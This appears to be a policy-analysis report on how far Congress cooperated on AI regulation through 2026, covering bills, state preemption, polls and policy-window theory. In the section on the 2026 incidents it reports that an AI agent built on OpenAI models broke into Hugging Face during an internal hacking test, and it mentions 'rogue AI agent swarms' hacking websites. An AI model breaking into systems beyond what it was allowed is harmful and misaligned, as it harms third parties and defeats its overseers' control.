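A sunset clause benefits the public because legislators must review the law when they know more. The 2015 surveillance reform might never have passed without one, and the 2001 war authorization has gone 25 years without a comparable deadline. But renewal can depend as much on how organized a law's supporters are as on how useful the law is. Congress let terrorism insurance expire at the end of 2014, restored it within two weeks, and renewed it in 2019 as part of a large spending law. Poor families had no comparable lobby when the child tax credit ran out.

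### Australia's gun laws

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, the conservative prime minister, John Howard, secured an agreement with every state and territory to ban most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, register all guns, and license only people with a good reason to own one. The Labor opposition supported him, though many rural conservatives were furious. The government bought back about 650,000 guns and paid for them with a temporary rise in a health tax.

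The core of Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement is still in place thirty years later. The buyback was hard to undo because the guns had been destroyed, and police had a permanent job running the licensing system. But eight state and territory legislatures had to put the agreement into effect, and some later loosened the details. By 2025 Australians owned more guns than before the buyback.

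The federal parliament was less united after gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in December 2025. It approved another buyback and stricter checks in January 2026, but the conservative opposition voted against them.

### Is survival the same as success?

A bad law can be as hard to repeal as a good one. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. If legislators rarely repeal laws for working badly, a law's age is weak evidence that it works.

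Section 215 lasted more than eighteen years. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 undercover testers got banned items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the agency carried on with new leadership and more training. The tests show that the agency can survive a very poor result, but not that it is useless, since screening may still deter attackers who don't know how often it fails.

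The same goes for laws that look successful. Terrorism insurance has paid no claims because no attack has triggered it, and nobody knows whether private insurers would by now have offered enough coverage without it. Gun deaths in Australia fell after 1996, but they were already falling, and researchers still disagree about how much the laws contributed. The expanded child tax credit has some of the clearest evidence of a benefit, at least while the money was being paid, but it lasted only one year.

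## How far did Congress cooperate on AI risk from 2023 to mid-2026?

Democrats and Republicans in Congress worked together on AI throughout these years, but by the end of June 2026 they had enacted only one law restricting its use. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, punishes people who publish sexual images of someone without consent, including fake images made with AI. Congress had not required companies to submit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for testing or to report accidents involving it.

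| Joint effort | Votes or sponsors | Result by the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insight Forums and roadmap, 2023–24 | Two senators from each party | Recommendations to committees |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) and bill (2025) | One senator from each party | Bill sent to committee |
| House task force report, December 2024 | Members of both parties | Recommendations |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Senate unanimous, House 409–2 | Law |
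| Removal of a moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Senate 99–1 | Moratorium blocked |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three House members from each party | Discussion draft |

### The closed forums and the roadmap

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings weren't enough to deal with AI. He and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. More than 150 experts took part, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Schumer said that more than 70 senators came to at least one forum (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*).

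Young said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. But few senators heard the discussion of extreme risks. Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) lists only two senators besides the hosts, both Democrats, as attending any part of that session. Schumer opened it by asking the 17 guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that those who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI.

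Senators in both parties objected to the secrecy. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend the first forum and called it "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech, according to The Washington Times (2023), and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren also asked why it had to be private. Mike Capps, an AI executive who took part in a later forum, defended the format, telling Fortune (2023) he thought senators had concentrated on learning because there were no television cameras to play to.

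The four senators published their roadmap in May 2024. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted over 80 recommendations, many of which the Chamber had long supported. The most prominent was to spend at least $32 billion on non-defence AI. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) gives this as an annual figure, while an Associated Press report published by WFTV gives it as a three-year total. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* notes that the roadmap made few specific calls for regulation. Schumer left the committees to write the laws and hoped some would pass by the end of the year.

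Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the closed-door forums, which they had opposed in 2023. They argue that without public hearings, neither journalists nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

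Zaller's model partly supports this criticism, because people can't follow cues from leaders who agree in private. But Hickok and Rotenberg don't show that open forums would have changed any votes. A Senate subcommittee led by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal held public hearings on AI in 2023, and their proposals didn't become law either.

### From licensing to a bill

Blumenthal and Hawley went further than the roadmap. In September 2023 they proposed an independent body to license AI developers (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, their proposal would also have let people sue AI companies for harm. The companies could not have relied on Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what users post.

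Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley took two years to introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced models and would bar companies from releasing a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Critics thought the bill went much too far. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that the government could end up nationalizing a model it judged dangerous.

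The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, was then promoting his own SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask regulators to waive or modify rules. On whether companies should need approval before releasing a model, Hawley was closer to Blumenthal than to Cruz.

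In the House, a bipartisan task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte published its final report on 17 December 2024. The Lexington Institute's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* says the task force's recommendations won broad respect. They weren't legislation, though, and Obernolte took almost eighteen months to publish a draft law that built on them.

### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

Cruz wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The act makes it a crime to publish such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate first passed the bill unanimously in the Congress that ended in January 2025, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Senate passed it unanimously again in February 2025.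 The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, as Engadget's *US Congress passes 'Take It Down' revenge porn bill* reports, and Donald Trump signed it in May.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz calls it "the only law in modern times regulating AI". Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, also listed it as the only enacted law in February 2026. Cruz's claim is fair if he means rules for private companies and individuals, but Congress had also passed provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI in the annual defence act.

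The act had advantages that a law on frontier AI would lack. Victims described the harm publicly, the First Lady campaigned for the bill, and nearly every state already had a law against such images. It also put the main duties on people who publish the images and websites that host them, rather than on the companies that build AI models. Critics worried about censorship, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that websites would delete lawful images because they wouldn't have time to check each complaint.

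A scandal produced another quick vote on the same subject. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of people without consent on a large scale. The bill then went to the House (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senators already agreed about this harm, so the scandal seems to have prompted them to act rather than changed their minds.

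### The fight over state laws

States passed their own AI laws while Congress debated. Large technology companies wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. A moratorium on state AI laws was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Senate rules keep most policies unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium to require states to pause their AI laws if they wanted additional federal broadband funds. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium.

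The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn feared that the moratorium would undermine state laws protecting children online. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium altogether. Democrats and Republicans gave somewhat different reasons:

- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said Congress shouldn't override good state consumer protection laws (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).
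- Republican opponents spoke of fake videos, jobs and the rights of state governments (The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025)).

The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote against removal, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own proposal. In September, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead" (Whitford, 2025, *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*). That month he published an AI plan aimed partly at preventing a "patchwork" of regulation (Roll Call, 2025, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*).

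In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that his administration judged too burdensome, and to consider withholding money from states that had them. He argued that the United States needed a single set of rules to keep pace with China. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors of both parties. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said an executive order couldn't block state laws.

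In March 2026, the White House then asked Congress for a law that combined preemption with protections for children and creators, but it opposed a new federal body to regulate AI. Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, wrote a bill with a similar combination. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, describes it as an attempt to win over Republican opponents. Her change of position suggests that some of the 99 senators objected only to preemption without federal protections.

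### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party supported it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) lists its main provisions for frontier AI:

- Large developers would have to plan for risks before releasing new models and report serious safety incidents to the government.
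- States could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the Commerce Department, would get a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

Independent auditors licensed by the center would also check developers with revenues above $500 million, and each violation could cost a developer $1 million.

The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the same text. Trahan spoke of threats to national security, safety and jobs, while the Republican Erin Houchin warned that fifty sets of state rules would let China get ahead (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan also argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. The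 short life of the CARES Act suggests that support from both parties isn't enough to make a policy last.

The draft had varied critics. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a "giveaway" to the AI industry. But NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the audits could expose trade secrets.

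Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Obernolte introduced it in June, but the bill record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives 23 July. The June date probably comes from the earlier draft. One of that summer's AI incidents became public between the two dates, and Houchin cited it in support of the bill, so only the draft shows what the sponsors could agree on before the incident.

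The FRONTIER Act would require audits, risk plans and incident reports, with stricter rules for larger developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

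The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that states would lose their powers immediately, while the new system of private auditors would take years to set up. Without the draft's three-year limit, preemption would be harder to undo.

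### What stood in the way?

Members of Congress often agreed about a harm but not about the remedy, and their disagreements didn't always follow party lines. Two Senate bills address the danger AI chatbots pose to children. Hawley's GUARD Act, with eight Democratic and four Republican cosponsors, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. A bill from Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz would instead give parents control through family accounts, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Both bills have support from both parties, so a compromise between the parties wouldn't by itself settle which remedy to adopt.

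Preemption was harder to settle because it was what many companies most wanted from a federal law and what many state officials most opposed. A weak federal law that preempted state laws could leave people with less protection than no federal law, so defenders of state laws had reason to reject a bill even if they liked its safety rules.

Members of Congress also disagreed about liability. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, while Cantwell said the Blackburn–Cruz compromise would give those companies "a brand-new shield against litigation", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The Great American AI Act would have left state attorneys general a role in enforcement, but the federal government could have halted a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

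Competition with China made it easier for Congress to agree on spending than on restrictions. Schumer mentioned China eight times in his short opening speech at the forum on national security, where most industry guests asked for more government funding. Cruz cited the same rivalry to argue against European-style rules that require approval in advance. The agreement on spending still produced little funding for safety work. A funding package before Congress in January 2026 allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a tenth of the annual amount proposed in the June draft.

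The industry's wealth gave it a lot of influence, but some of its largest companies lost the 99–1 vote. Money may be more useful for stopping a law than for passing one, because a bill can fail at many stages. But unions and consumer groups, not only companies, opposed the June draft.

Splitting AI among several committees could also slow a bill down. Orrick's *Senators release roadmap for federal AI policy* (2024) notes that no single Senate committee covers AI, which was one reason for Schumer's forums. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees. As late as November 2026, when a Democratic senator proposed a special committee on AI, Cruz said it made "no sense" to take the subject away from existing committees.

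### Public concern before the summer of 2026

Americans had become more worried about AI by the time the June draft appeared. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share who were more concerned rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

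These totals don't show the gap between the parties. Hickok and Rotenberg say that Democrats and Republicans share the concern but give no figures by party. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, which suggests that worry about AI wasn't confined to Democrats, although the governors may have been defending their own powers as well as their voters' views.

The surveys also don't establish issue consensus on frontier AI. Someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of a lost job or a fake video rather than a catastrophe, and may not want the audits that Obernolte and Trahan proposed. Pew conducted its June 2026 survey just before the summer's incidents, so it is a useful baseline for general worry. But without figures by party, it can't be used to judge whether those incidents brought Democrats and Republicans together.

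## Did the AI incidents of 2026 unite Congress and the public?

The incidents brought together small groups of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Most Americans in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but many had been worried about AI before the summer. There was no sign of a rally behind Donald Trump.

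The main shock came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The agent was built on OpenAI's models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal test of the models' hacking ability.

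| Date | Days since the disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 23 July | 2 | A Democrat and a Republican introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 10 September | 51 | Senators from both parties are reportedly close to introducing a safety bill |
| 12 September | 53 | The head of Anthropic calls for slower AI development |
| 14 September | 55 | Trump calls the danger a hoax |
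| 29 September | 70 | Senate talks are at a standstill, and AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 3 December | 135 | Congress considers limits on chip exports |

### Two bursts of activity

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill directly to the breach. It would require developers of the largest AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

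Yet the bill might not cover the breach that drew attention to it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran had probably written much of the bill before they heard about the breach. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same day, also came from an earlier draft. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, presented a full set of AI proposals on the day of OpenAI's disclosure (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026).

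The breach may therefore have opened a policy window, a period when a problem has enough attention and agreement that Congress can pass a law it otherwise could not. But the first bills to benefit were ones members had already prepared.

A second burst of activity came in September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, ties it to public warnings by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to test advanced models, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The main negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune and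 Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

The kill switch bill came seven weeks after that report. Most rallies in public opinion peak within days or weeks of a shock, so the September activity looks more like a response to the employees' warnings, with the breach as a useful example. Both could have mattered, since the warnings might have attracted less attention if an AI agent had not just broken into a company.

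### How the Senate talks stalled

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to slow down. Trump rejected the idea two days later, calling the danger of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Other Republicans were less dismissive but did not agree on what to do. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes their positions the next day:

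- Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China.
- Thune called the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar the "right approach", but doubted that it would get anywhere soon.
- Thom Tillis disputed Trump's word "hoax", but wanted industry to start the work of regulation.
- Hawley wanted the government to put its informal testing of AI models on a firmer footing.

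Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the bill, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, the same objection that had divided Congress in 2025.

By 16 September the window for passing a law before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate that day to pass a bill requiring an AI kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. He thought nothing more ambitious could pass before the election, and probably not afterwards either. Even his request failed (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*).

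Cruz and Klobuchar then confirmed that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the parties hadn't agreed on a text (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The report appeared on 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Cruz also blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills that day (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Meanwhile, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so it created no legal duty, but it gave Republicans who preferred self-regulation an example to cite.

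Trump's opposition probably discouraged Republicans from supporting a bill, since he could veto it. But the talks continued for two weeks after his post, and several disagreements began before the breach. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that Democrats were already split between compromise and sweeping regulation. In September, Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency existed, which went far beyond anything Klobuchar was negotiating.

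Republicans were divided too. The day after Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he blocked one by Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated fakes of themselves (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)). Blackburn and Warner had both asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, so Cruz's objections don't show how many senators would have voted for either bill.

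### Did the public become more worried?

The best poll from after the incidents is AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. It found that 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% say the pace is about right and 8% say it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). The table compares these results with polls taken before the incidents.

| Poll | Finding | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
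|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | AI's costs outweigh its benefits | 57% | – | – |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest should come first | – | 83% | 77% |
| Fox News, earlier poll | The use of AI is moving too fast | 60% | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The earlier Fox News poll has the most similar question. If it included about 1,000 people, the usual size of a Fox poll, sampling error alone could produce a difference between it and AP-NORC's poll of

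$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000} + \frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{2140}} \approx 0.037$$

or almost 4 points, which is about the size of the apparent rise. Fox also asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its *development*. The two polls don't show that the incidents made people more worried. A repeat of Pew Research Center's June question on whether people were more concerned than excited about AI would be a better test.

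Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast in the earlier Fox poll, so neither the incidents nor Trump's "hoax" post created the partisan gap on the pace of development, which is now 22 points. The gap could have grown since the Fox poll, but Fox and AP-NORC worded their questions too differently for a reliable comparison.

Voters also already distrusted both parties on AI before the incidents, according to the NBC poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. After the incidents, about four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party. The poll questions differed, but neither party seems to have persuaded the public that it could handle AI.

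### A leader rally, an issue consensus, or neither?

The public almost certainly did not rally behind Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. His rating on AI might have been even worse before July, but a rise to such a low level would hardly count as the country uniting behind him.

Both the patriotism and opinion-leadership accounts would predict the absence of a rally. The threat came from an American company's own test, and Trump denied that it was serious, so there was little to stir patriotism. Democrats also spoke out, calling for stronger rules than he would accept.

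People in both parties partly agreed on what the government should do about AI. About eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Similar shares wanted the government to protect workers. Republicans and Democrats agreed less about other aims. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and Democrats gave more to the environment.

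This consensus was more about goals than laws. Keeping AI under human control is easy to support because the poll question leaves out any trade-offs, and people who agree on it may disagree about audits, shutdown orders or a pause. In the May poll by Fox News (2026), agreement weakened when the questions became more specific. More than three-quarters of each party put the public interest first, but six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act alone.

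Political leaders disagreed from the start in 2026, and their talks ended before they had reached a common position. Most people in both parties still shared the same basic goals when AP-NORC finished its interviews, the day before Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled. After September 11, by contrast, politicians agreed for months before they divided.

Zaller's model predicts that this division will eventually spread to the public, starting with people who follow politics closely. Two weeks after Trump's post, 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, so many had not adopted his view, though some may never have heard it. A single poll can't show whether Republican concern was stable or already falling, so we can't use it to estimate how long public agreement lasts.

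AI incidents might still produce a law, even though the Senate talks failed. The breach, the employees' warnings, an approaching election and a president opposed to regulation all coincided over a few months, so it's impossible to tell from this one case which mattered most. The breach was also mild compared with the shocks that have caused large rallies. A deadlier incident, or the same one early in the term of a president who favoured regulation, might have had a different result.

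### What did the election change?

The campaign made cooperation harder even where the parties agreed on the problem. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to stop households paying for the power grid upgrades that data centres need. Senate Democrats blocked it on 30 September. It got 57 of the 60 votes it needed, with only four Democrats in favour.

Democrats objected that the bill only required state regulators to *consider* charging the companies, which Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, dismissed as "totally optional" (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). But the bill's sponsor, the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, was in a close race for re-election, and Democrats knew its passage could help him (Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate*, 2026). Hawley agreed that the bill was weak but thought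 it better than nothing (Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted's Campaign*).

Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bill that included protections for electricity customers (Crowell & Moring). Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 20 Democrats must have supported it. It also changed the rules for federal permits, which may have won some of those votes, but the timing suggests the campaign had been part of the obstacle.

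Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This isn't clearly a mandate to regulate frontier AI, because the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Candidates in both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

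Some members kept working across party lines. In November two Democrats and Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen House members. They want the caucus to quickly investigate the causes of future AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. Two Democrats and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy also released an outline of a bill called SAFE AI.

The FRONTIER Act, the most developed bipartisan bill, may lose its Republican author, Obernolte. Trahan has rewritten it so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Her version would also require companies to disclose when they use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their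 caucus chair in November, also opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules.

Winning a majority gave Democrats less reason to accept the preemption that Republicans wanted, though they still need Republican votes to make law. If every Democrat supports a bill in the new Congress:

1. It needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so at least 4 Republicans must join them.
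2. If Trump vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him.
3. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, or at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

A bill that Democrats write alone could therefore pass the House easily but never become law. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban on superintelligence in January (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*), so Democrats will also have to decide how strictly they want to regulate AI.

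#### The lame-duck session

Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass his kill switch bill in the lame-duck session after the election, but in late November the bill was still in committee. By then the AI measures most likely to pass were limits on selling advanced chips to China.

A different scandal had drawn attention to those limits. Press reports had linked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to a suspected Chinese spy. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that members of both parties responded by calling for tighter controls. Their proposals would give Congress more say over exports and require companies to track where their chips go. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

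Leaders who had disagreed about AI safety could agree on chips partly because the threat came from a foreign rival. They also had bills ready, as Lieu and Obernolte had in July, and could attach them to legislation that Trump would find hard to veto. As of 3 December, Congress had not passed the restrictions. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, said there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

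## How can anyone act on agreement that may not last?

Anyone who wants a law after an AI crisis should finish most of the drafting and bargaining before the crisis. Congress has approved emergency money and wider powers within weeks of a shock, but new systems of regulation have often taken more than a year, by which time most rallies are over. But preparation isn't enough. Members of Congress had several AI bills ready in the summer of 2026 and had passed none of them by early December.

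### Why attention often produces no law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of policy windows in 1984. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, explain, he thought three kinds of activity go on separately in government:

- Problems compete for policymakers' attention.
- Experts and officials develop proposals, whether or not anyone is asking for them.
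- Elections, interest groups and the national mood change what politicians will support.

A window for action opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide. A crisis can make people recognize the problem and sometimes creates the political will to address it, but someone still needs to have a workable proposal.

Kingdon called a crisis that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will change the agenda. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most of the disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed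 which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then often tried to expand or contain the issue.

An issue that reaches the agenda may still not lead to a law. Woodslane's description of Birkland's book *After Disaster* contrasts the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Outrage at the visible damage from the oil ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress. The nuclear accident led to less change because its effects were harder to see and people were already divided over nuclear power. The AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face was more like Three Mile Island, because it did little damage that the public could see.

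*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how Nicole Herweg and colleagues separate the agenda window, when supporters connect a proposal to a problem, from the decision window, when they look for the votes to adopt it. Vetoes and party numbers matter mostly in the decision window. In 2026, the breach and the AI employees' warnings helped to open an agenda window, but the Senate talks stalled before a decision window opened.

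DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which windows for policy change tended to open only after several events had revealed the same problem. Accounting reform followed this pattern in 2002. According to the SEC Historical Society, the collapse of the energy company Enron brought only a modest response from Congress. Further scandals, above all at the telecoms company WorldCom, together with a falling stock market and an approaching election, made a much broader law possible. An AI bill that stalls after one incident could therefore pass after the next.

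### How long do laws take after a shock?

| Law | Counted from | Signed | Days | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | National emergency, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 | Unemployment insurance and small-business loan programs |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program (bank bailout) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | A Treasury plan |
| Patriot Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Earlier surveillance proposals |
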